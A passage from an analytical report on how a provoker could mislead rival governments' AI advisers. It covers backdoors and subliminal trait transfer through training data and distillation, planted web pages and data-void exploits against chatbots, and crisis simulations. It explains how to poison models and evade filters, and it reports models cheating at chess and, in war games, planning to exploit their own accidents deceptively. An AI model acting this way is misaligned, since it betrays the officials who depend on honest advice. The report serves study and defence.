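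Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attack succeeded more often with each increase in model size they tested. They also note that their backdoor reproduces one fixed command. It is still unknown whether an attacker can plant behaviour that adapts to the situation.

### How a trait passes from teacher to student

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, can give the student traits that appear nowhere in the training material. They called this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Cloud's team instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher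 was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model.

Cloud's team also proved a theorem that accounts for the role of the common base, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change Δ in its parameters. For a given input, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each parameter affects the outputs. The student starts from the same base and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If the training penalises the squared difference, the step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Its component in the direction of Δ is proportional to

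Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or does not move in that direction at all. A student from a different base has a different J, so the terms no longer combine into a square, and the step could lead anywhere.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later complicated the matter in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose training histories researchers know in detail. They gave teacher models a preference for one animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and compared those students with controls that had learned from unbiased models.

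| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits therefore transfer much more strongly when teacher and student share a starting point, but they can transfer without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few per cent, up from none before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to parts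 of the signal that are specific to one model.

Some experiments have found no advantage for students that share the teacher's base model. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students with a different base acquired the trait at least as strongly as those with the teacher's base in all eight comparisons. The paper's proposed explanation is that models trained separately on similar text come to arrange related words in similar ways. Tang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for a common base when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the tokens the teacher had picked. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, which give the student a more direct hint. When the researchers removed the animal names in a related version of this experiment, almost nothing passed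 from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

Most of this evidence concerns a liking for animals, and Tang and colleagues ran most of their detailed experiments on models with 160 million parameters. Skills may transfer less well between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. The accuracy of a student from the same base rose from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

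### Why a rare trigger is harder to inherit

A backdoor is a harder test of inheritance than a preference, because the student must pick up both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse a request when a trigger appeared. In both studies, inheritance depended on whether the student saw the teacher's token probabilities or only the sampled text.

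| Backdoor | What the student saw | Training examples | Triggered behaviour in student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French after a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 90,000 | 23.5% | 0.0% without a woman's name |
| The same | Sampled numbers | 4.5 million | 8.5% at the end, 17.0% at an earlier stage | 0.0% without a woman's name |
| Refusal after a trigger (Mansurov and colleagues) | Sampled numbers or text | 3,000 | 1.72% | 2.19% in the base models |
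| The same | Token probabilities | 3,000 | 20.47% on average, 85.5% at most | 2.19% in the base models |

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. The refusal backdoor did not pass to students trained on sampled outputs, but it did pass to students trained on probabilities. The French backdoor passed both ways, although sampled numbers required 50 times as much data. Mansurov and colleagues might have found some transfer with millions of examples instead of 3,000. The teacher and students in the French experiment had the same base model. Results for the three students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent, so chance in training has a large effect, and Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once.

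The formula for subliminal learning suggests why a student is less likely to inherit a backdoor with a rare trigger than a broad tendency. The student learns from JΔ, the difference between the teacher's outputs and the base model's on the training inputs. A broad tendency changes the outputs slightly on almost every input, so nearly every example carries some signal. A well-hidden backdoor leaves the outputs almost unchanged unless the trigger is present, and the distillation data do not contain the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues give a similar explanation.

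The small remaining difference is easier to detect from probabilities than from samples. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model picks a certain number 10 per cent of the time and the teacher picks it 10.5 per cent of the time. A student trained on the probabilities gets the gap directly, while one trained only on samples needs about 3,600 of them before the random variation is even as small as the gap.

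Broad tendencies passed from teacher to student more successfully in both studies. Mansurov and colleagues found that teachers with extra knowledge of a science test passed some of it on through sampled text, raising the students' average score from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent. That is only about ten more correct answers on a 198-question test, so the evidence is modest. Dubiński and colleagues found stronger evidence when they steered a teacher into cheating at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers, with access to its probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

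### What a provoker could use

A provoker who wants to mislead two governments through poisoned text has to plant it before the developers collect their data, which may be years before a crisis he can't foresee. He does not need to know which models the governments will choose if he can reach the sources that many developers use. Tilde's training text came mostly from large public collections of web pages, and Hu and colleagues trained their models on a collection from the same project as one of Tilde's sources. A planted document could therefore end up in the training text of two models with no common ancestor. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such documents can get through realistic collection pipelines.

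A provoker who poisons training data does not necessarily control the result. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three models with the same design and the same poison averaged 10.5 per cent for the rare string, although one reached 20.0 per cent. Models from different developers would presumably vary more. As with forgeries, a provoker could rehearse on a public base model, then wait for ministries to adapt it. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor in that study, but the experiments did not cover a ministry's own training on military documents. In the earlier notation for deceiving two governments, a reliable backdoor in a shared base model would raise both the chance that each deception works (s) and the correlation between them (φ), the combination that would help a provoker most.

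The trigger is also difficult to choose because it has to appear in both advisers' inputs at about the same time, and the two governments may work in different languages. Ordinary words would appear without the attacker's help, but they would also appear in peacetime, when an odd answer could expose the backdoor. A rarer phrase would be safer until the crisis, but the attacker would then have to place it in both governments' documents, which is the same problem faced by anyone who attacks the advisers while they are in use.

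The two advisers have to blame opposite states, so the planted behaviour would also have to adapt to whichever government the adviser served. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed output.

A general habit of reading a rival's ambiguous moves as hostile would avoid this problem, since each adviser would apply it to its own government's rival. It needs no trigger, and the distillation studies suggest that such a broad tendency would pass from teacher to student more easily than a backdoor. But it would affect everyday answers, so officials who compared the adviser's past assessments with what happened might notice it. No experiment described here passed on such a habit. If one arose by accident in a popular base model, however, a provoker would only have to find it, and he could look for it in a public copy.

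### Filtering and detection

Developers can remove suspect material before training. Tilde blocked web domains that spread propaganda, using blacklists that include the work of Latvia's media regulator. It still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text, so it sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Tilde did not apply the topic filter to other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues describe the procedure but do not measure how much propaganda it caught or how much reliable material it removed. A developer of an intelligence adviser could hardly delete everything about war and geopolitics.

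How good a filter must be depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs. If 100 documents are too few to work, as in the gibberish experiment, and a provoker plants 10,000, the filter would have to catch 99 per cent of them. Hu and colleagues also argue that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. Their runs with less poison are more encouraging, at least for the rare-string trigger. A filter that caught 90 per cent of their half a million documents would have left about 50,000, and at that level the backdoor worked on 0.8 per cent of prompts instead of 20.0 per cent. They did not repeat the test with the ordinary-text trigger, which was more successful.

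Distillation offers a partial safeguard, since a student model trained only on text sampled from its teacher inherits less of a backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues warn that training the student on the teacher's probabilities instead can pass on both useful skills and hidden behaviour more effectively. They advise developers not to rely on distillation to remove a teacher's hidden traits.

Once a model exists, finding a flaw in it is difficult for someone who doesn't know what to look for. General test scores are no help, as the matching results for the clean and poisoned agents show. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method for inherited traits that does not require a guess in advance. They train copies of one base model on several sets of data from the same teacher, each for a different task, and compare how the parameters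 change. A trait that the teacher puts into everything it writes should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the effect of a skill should vary from task to task. For any direction of change, they define its inconsistency as

ρ = variance across the datasets ÷ (average)².

The method looks for the direction that changes most consistently. If the trait's inconsistency is at most a tenth of any skill's, then provably no more than about 1 per cent of the estimate points away from the trait, apart from a small error term. An inspector can then exaggerate that direction to see what the model starts to talk about, or remove the direction from the model.

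Egan and colleagues report that this method recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method needs a student with the same base as the teacher, and it always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. They argue that a trait which passes on unevenly is not much of a threat, because the student will not show it reliably. That may be true of a bias in everyday answers, but a backdoor is meant to stay inactive in nearly every situation, and a provoker may need it to work only once.

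Hu and colleagues trust monitoring a model's behavior more than cleaning its training data. They recommend limiting an agent's permissions and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. These controls would have stopped their own backdoor when the agent tried to run the attacker's program. As with hidden instructions, the controls do less for an AI adviser, because a monitor could not simply block every warning that a rival is about to strike.

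## Planted web content in working chatbots, and the AI that rival militaries use

Poisoned training text has no effect until a developer collects it, but a chatbot that searches the web can read a planted page within days. Since 2022 a network of pro-Russian websites has published millions of such pages, and several teams have measured how often public chatbots repeat them. An AI intelligence adviser may run on the same model as a public chatbot and read some of the same pages. Whether one planted page could reach both an American and a Chinese adviser depends on facts about the two militaries that are only partly public.

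### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. VIGINUM called the network Portal Kombat, but most researchers now call it Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and covers 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites only copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and in 2024 they published more than 3.6 million articles. Bergmanis and colleagues cite VIGINUM's discovery to explain why Tilde kept the network's pages out of its training text.

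Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that the network's content is written for machines. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan had reason to exaggerate his reach to people who might pay him, so the remark is weak evidence of a plan.

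*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. These citations can carry the material past restrictions on sanctioned Russian outlets such as RT and into any model that learns from Wikipedia. The lab also found that ChatGPT and Gemini used the network's content in answers without mentioning its links to Russia.

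### Why the audits disagree

Four audits from 2025 tested how much of this material reaches users, and their results range from a few per cent to a third.

| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, for NewsGuard | Ten Western chatbots | 450 | Answer repeats a falsehood from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 416 | Answer supports a false Kremlin claim | 5% |
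| The same | The same | 416 | Answer cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, for ISD | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 300 | Answer cites a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity, Qwen Chat | 600 per chatbot | Conversation cites a disinformation site | 14%, 15%, 3.5%, 4% |

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims. It asked about each claim in three ways: one question was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one was written as if by a user who wanted to produce propaganda. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 per cent of responses, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no answer in the rest. According to UNITED24 Media, all ten chatbots repeated at least one claim, and seven cited Pravda articles directly.

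In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. For their own audit, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, working from Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five asked about very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites.

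Whether an answer cited Pravda depended on the question and the chatbot. Each question received 32 answers. The 160 answers to the NewsGuard questions contained 14 citations of Pravda sites, the 160 answers to the very specific questions contained 20, and the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained none. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and its effect remained significant after Alyukov and colleagues controlled for question type and location. Location seems to have mattered much less, since Gemini supported falsehoods in 13.5 per cent of answers in both cities. However, all the questions were in English, and two European cities are a narrow test.

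A chatbot can also cite a page without endorsing its claims. Only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds included some kind of warning, and about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". An official would find the "conflicting reports" answers hard to handle because they present a fabrication as an open question.

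*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested chatbots with questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Overall, 18 per cent of answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, including the broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the whole test led to the Pravda network. The study gives no figure for how many of the answers were false.

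The number of sources a chatbot uses also matters. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four chatbots about 100 claims. The American GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Alibaba's Qwen Chat, which is Chinese, about 8, which helps explain why GPT-5 cited disinformation sites more often. But GPT-5 relied less on unreliable sources within each answer. When Qwen Chat cited one, about 60 per cent of the facts in its answer rested on such sources.

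The lower figures are the better guide to an AI intelligence adviser's behavior when an analyst asks a neutral question about a subject that many reliable outlets cover. But a crisis may begin with an obscure event and an analyst who already suspects the rival, and both push the rate up.

### Data voids

A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that planted content dominates searches for it. Alyukov and colleagues use this idea, which comes from research on search engines, to explain their results. They argue that chatbots cited Pravda because they had found nothing better, and that this required no campaign to "groom" the models. They note that the Pravda network translates everything it can find, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on neglected subjects. They also acknowledge that they did not test every other explanation.

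The dispute over what the Russian network intended matters less to a provoker, who could deliberately target a data void, a subject with little or no coverage. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods about such subjects, published one web page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in some form in 31 per cent of the 504 answers, and in nearly all of those the chatbot both used the page's content and linked to it.

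That figure covers all 149 answers that used the planted content, including 40 that hedged or cautioned the reader. The other 109, about 22 per cent of all answers, passed on a fabrication without comment. Sceptical questions drew warnings more often but did not reliably keep the planted page out of the answers. The success rate rose to between 37.5 and 39.3 per cent when questions used more of the planted story's vocabulary. An analyst following up an anonymous tip would probably type in the tip's own words.

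The three chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they fell for a page. A double deception depends more on whether they fell for the same pages, which can be roughly estimated from the results. Pages on the most established site appeared in 56 per cent of answers, those on newer sites in 29 per cent, and those on obscure sites never. If the chatbots were otherwise fooled independently, these differences between sites alone would give a φ of about 0.14 for ChatGPT with Gemini, 0.15 for ChatGPT with Sonar Pro and 0.29 for Gemini with Sonar Pro. The true values are probably higher, because Guerra and colleagues also found that some voids were much easier to exploit than others for reasons they could not identify. The correlation comes from the web, although three competing companies make the chatbots.

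Planted content was most likely to succeed in voids around breaking news, where its odds were about three and a half times the average. In the first hours after an explosion or a collision at sea, few reliable accounts exist, and search engines favour recent pages. Governments have secret sources that a chatbot lacks, but they may also know little in those hours.

The experiment did not reproduce the conditions of a crisis. Its "breaking news" concerned trade shows, conferences and funding announcements, and Guerra and colleagues collected the answers 25 days after they published the pages. Search engines took up to two days to list even the pages on the established site, so a void that closes within hours might close before an ordinary planted page appeared in search results. One invented story tied to a heavily reported subject, the Epstein files, succeeded only 11 per cent of the time.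 This is a single case, but it fits the expectation that planted stories do worse on heavily covered subjects, and a military clash between great powers would also attract heavy coverage. A provoker's best chance may be a minor incident that few journalists have noticed.

### Fabricated pictures of war

During real wars, users have already asked chatbots whether fake images are genuine. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined 312 replies about the video from Grok, the chatbot built into X. Before X displayed a correction written by its users, 31 per cent of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied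 the damage within the same minute. Grok became more accurate once it could cite the correction, but some replies still called the footage real.

This inconsistency limits how much a provoker gains when rival advisers descend from the same model. Suppose both governments had run this model, each had asked it once, and its answers varied at random. Both would have heard that the damage was real about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), the same rate as for two unrelated models that each erred 31 per cent of the time. A shared flaw makes two advisers fail together only to the extent that each fails consistently on the same input. Alyukov and colleagues measured that consistency for text and found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a false claim in only 3 to 4 per cent of repeats, and Gemini in 17 per cent.

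When users asked about another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok sometimes called it authentic and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported real strikes, which made the fake video plausible. An AI adviser could make the same mistake if it combined a forged image with true reports.

NPR (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini also misidentified a picture, recognising that it was not from the Israel-Iran war but attributing it to other military operations. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) documents Grok's errors during the war that began in February 2026. Grok gave wrong places and dates for footage, confused real material with AI-made material, and answered differently depending on the language of the question.

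Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has the most useful record of chatbot errors for comparing companies. From February 2026 it put the claims it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, and published 39 major errors from the first five months. In 33 of these, the chatbots answered before Full Fact's own article came out. In 12 of those 33, models from at least two companies made the same mistake. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all accepted as real a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power station, and Grok and a Gemini model did the same with a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral. Grok and ChatGPT both mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv.

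The chatbots also made different mistakes about the same picture. Grok misidentified a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea, and a Gemini model placed it at a festival in Nevada. Two officials comparing those answers would see that at least one was wrong. But if the question is only whether a convincing fake is real, two wrong answers will always match, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

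Full Fact lists the chatbots' errors but not how many questions they answered correctly, so its list gives no failure rate. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developers' channel and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections weaken the trial more as a test of consumer products than as a warning about AI advisers, because a ministry might well connect an older model through the same kind of channel.

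### American and Chinese models on the same claims

All of Full Fact's models were American, as were the three that Guerra and colleagues tested. The best comparison between the United States and China is Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), which tested ten Western chatbots and DeepSeek for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favoured China, in English and in Mandarin. Together the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. DeepSeek repeated them 30 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in Mandarin.

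At least one false claim, that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te, misled American, Chinese and French chatbots. Asked in Mandarin, Mistral's chatbot confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. DeepSeek cited the Chinese-language site of Russia's Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that VIGINUM has tied to employees of Chinese state media. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media give Taiwan's local politics little coverage, which would make the subject a data void.

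The published totals do not show how often such agreement occurs. Across both languages, DeepSeek repeated falsehoods 40 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 13 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent of questions. If DeepSeek was wrong on every question that ChatGPT got wrong, the figure would be 13 per cent. The totals are therefore compatible with any correlation φ between their errors from about −0.3 to 0.5, and only the answers to each question would narrow that range.

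Chinese chatbots' failures in a later NewsGuard audit are easy to overinterpret. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. Both groups faced the same claims, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The audit counts both refusals and false answers as failures, but a provoker cannot exploit a refusal.

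The audits show that the same story can enter systems on both sides, but agreement on these particular claims would not set two governments against each other. A falsehood that favors China makes both advisers misjudge Taiwan or the West in the same direction, and Chinese officials might know it was false because their own state media had invented it.

### The models the two militaries use

Neither military publishes a list of the models its AI advisers run on. The public facts below date from 2024 and 2025, and either side may have changed models since.

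In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose public chatbots all appear in the NewsGuard audits. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. According to the announcement, the tool grounds its answers in Google Search, so at least one American military system reads the open web. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, and officials presented it mainly as a tool for research, paperwork and image analysis. Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded to Scale AI in March 2025, comes closer to an AI adviser. It is meant to help the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe draw up plans and test them in simulation.

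The Chinese evidence consists mostly of research papers, patents and tenders. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from institutions including the People's Liberation Army's (PLA's) Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model that anyone can download, into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Their paper describes an experiment and does not show that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. In October 2025 Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. What a buyer requests in a tender may differ from what it receives or how it uses it. A June 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future described a patent application from the Academy of Military Science for a model trained on several kinds of intelligence, including open sources.

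### Known lines of descent

Llama is the clearest link, because developers on both sides have built military tools on it. Days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and contractors use Llama, and Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for planning operations and studying an adversary's weak points. But ChatBIT was built on an early Llama, and Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch on far more text. The two tools' base models come from the same company and share some training material, but they are different models, so the transfer that Gupta and colleagues found among fine-tuned versions of one model may not extend to these tools.

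DeepSeek may provide a closer link. In January 2025 it released its R1 model and several smaller versions, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1. The Llama versions descend from the Llama 3 generation, so a PLA office that installed one would be running a relative of Defense Llama. An office that used the full R1 would not, and a tender that specifies only "DeepSeek" could refer to either.

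Distillation could also connect the two countries' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article on R1 that the web pages it had collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Either way, DeepSeek's models learned partly from American ones. Since traits usually pass more weakly between models with different bases, this link is probably less useful to a provoker than a common base would be.

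Models adapted from the same base can still make different mistakes. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models that developers had adapted from one base, apparently Google's Gemma, for different language communities. It tested them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten contested claims about Russia's war in Ukraine, such as the denial of the killings at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the model adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly. This is the nearest published parallel to rival states adapting one model. Each developer's training changed how the model handled the same falsehoods, in a direction that few people would have predicted from its intended users.

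### Whether one page could reach both

Rival advisers could more plausibly share a weakness through the web than through a common ancestor, because both might search for news of the same event. But Google Search is blocked in China, so a Chinese adviser would use a different index, mostly in Chinese. In the July 2026 audit, the sources differed by language, with Sputnik's Chinese sites appearing nine times in the Mandarin answers and no English answer citing any Sputnik site.

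The separation is incomplete. In that audit, Copilot cited an English-language site in support of the Taiwan petition. In ISD's test, ChatGPT used the same English RT article, reposted by an Azerbaijani site, to answer questions in Italian, Spanish and German. The Pravda network exists to spread the same story in many languages. A provoker could do this on a small scale with two pages, one for each index, blaming Washington in the page meant for Beijing and Beijing in the other.

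Blocking known propaganda sites offers limited protection, partly because a blacklist misses sites that nobody has identified yet. Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites during conversations and blacklists untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot still repeated 38 per cent of the false claims across both languages, in one case with Xinhua as its source.

The most consequential systems may never search the web. Classified networks are normally cut off from it, and a model there would see only what people and automated feeds bring in. Intelligence services collect open sources on a large scale, so a planted page could still arrive as an item in a digest, possibly without the signs that would have made a reader doubt the original. Both sides keep secret what those feeds contain, how analysts filter them and which models read them. This secrecy also hampers the provoker,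 who can test planted pages on public chatbots, as Guerra and colleagues did, but cannot see whether a page has reached either government's adviser.

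## Crisis simulations and the weight people give to machine advice

If planted evidence deceives both governments' AI advisers, what happens next depends on what the advisers recommend and how much weight officials give their recommendations. Researchers have studied the first question with simulated crises and the second with experiments on people. None of the simulations described here gave planted evidence to any adviser, but they do show how language models behave once a crisis looks real, which is the situation a provoker wants to create.

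### Games in which models lead the states

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early simulation in which language models ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the run began without conflict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

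Those models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations, so every rival in effect had the same adviser. But they ran no games with a mixture of models, so the results can't show whether using the same model on every side made escalation more likely.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed their opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions formed a 30-step ladder, adapted from Kahn's work on escalation, running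 from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be as little as an alert, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. An adviser that behaved like these models and wrongly believed that the rival had taken such a step would probably not recommend backing down.

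The rules encouraged this behaviour. The players were competing for territory, every game had a winner, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. Deadlines mattered most. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than a nuclear alert or show of force, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Still, a provoker who forges a warning of attack also sets a deadline by choosing when the attack will supposedly come.

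One feature of the game resembles false evidence. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew it was an accident. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and twice they turned a limited nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. However, there was no third party, and the opponent saw a real event in the game and misjudged only the intention behind it.

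Schelling proposed that rivals should reassure each other after a mishap, but in several games a model planned to exploit the misunderstanding its own accident had caused. Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Gemini, playing against a copy of itself, reasoned that its accident had probably made the opponent think it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to secure its territorial gains. Reassurance works only if the side that had the accident wants to tell the truth about it, and these games gave players little reason to do so.

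### The same model on both sides

Three of Payne's games set a model against a copy of itself.

| Players | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, a dispute that tested an alliance, a game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached tactical nuclear use, and one between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic strikes. These results are only suggestive, because each pairing played one game and the three games in the table used different scenarios. They do not support the idea that a common model makes war more likely in general.

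The simulation results fit better with the idea that a common model gives both sides the same bias. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points on a scale where all-out war scores 1,000, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. If both capitals relied on an adviser with GPT-5.2's bias, a forged warning would have to overcome optimism on both sides, whereas advisers with Gemini's bias would make both sides readier to believe it.

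### Asking for one recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models as advisers than games in which the models make the decisions. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked four American and four Chinese models what a nuclear-armed state should do. The options were no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order.

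The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose actual use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never chose it. The models look much more cautious here than in Payne's games, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

Repetition explains part of the gap, because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions by the two sides combined. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it, half the actual figure. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the fictional states and the way each move provokes the next. Officials who consult an adviser once, at the start of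 a scare, may therefore get milder advice than officials who consult one every hour as both sides respond to each other.

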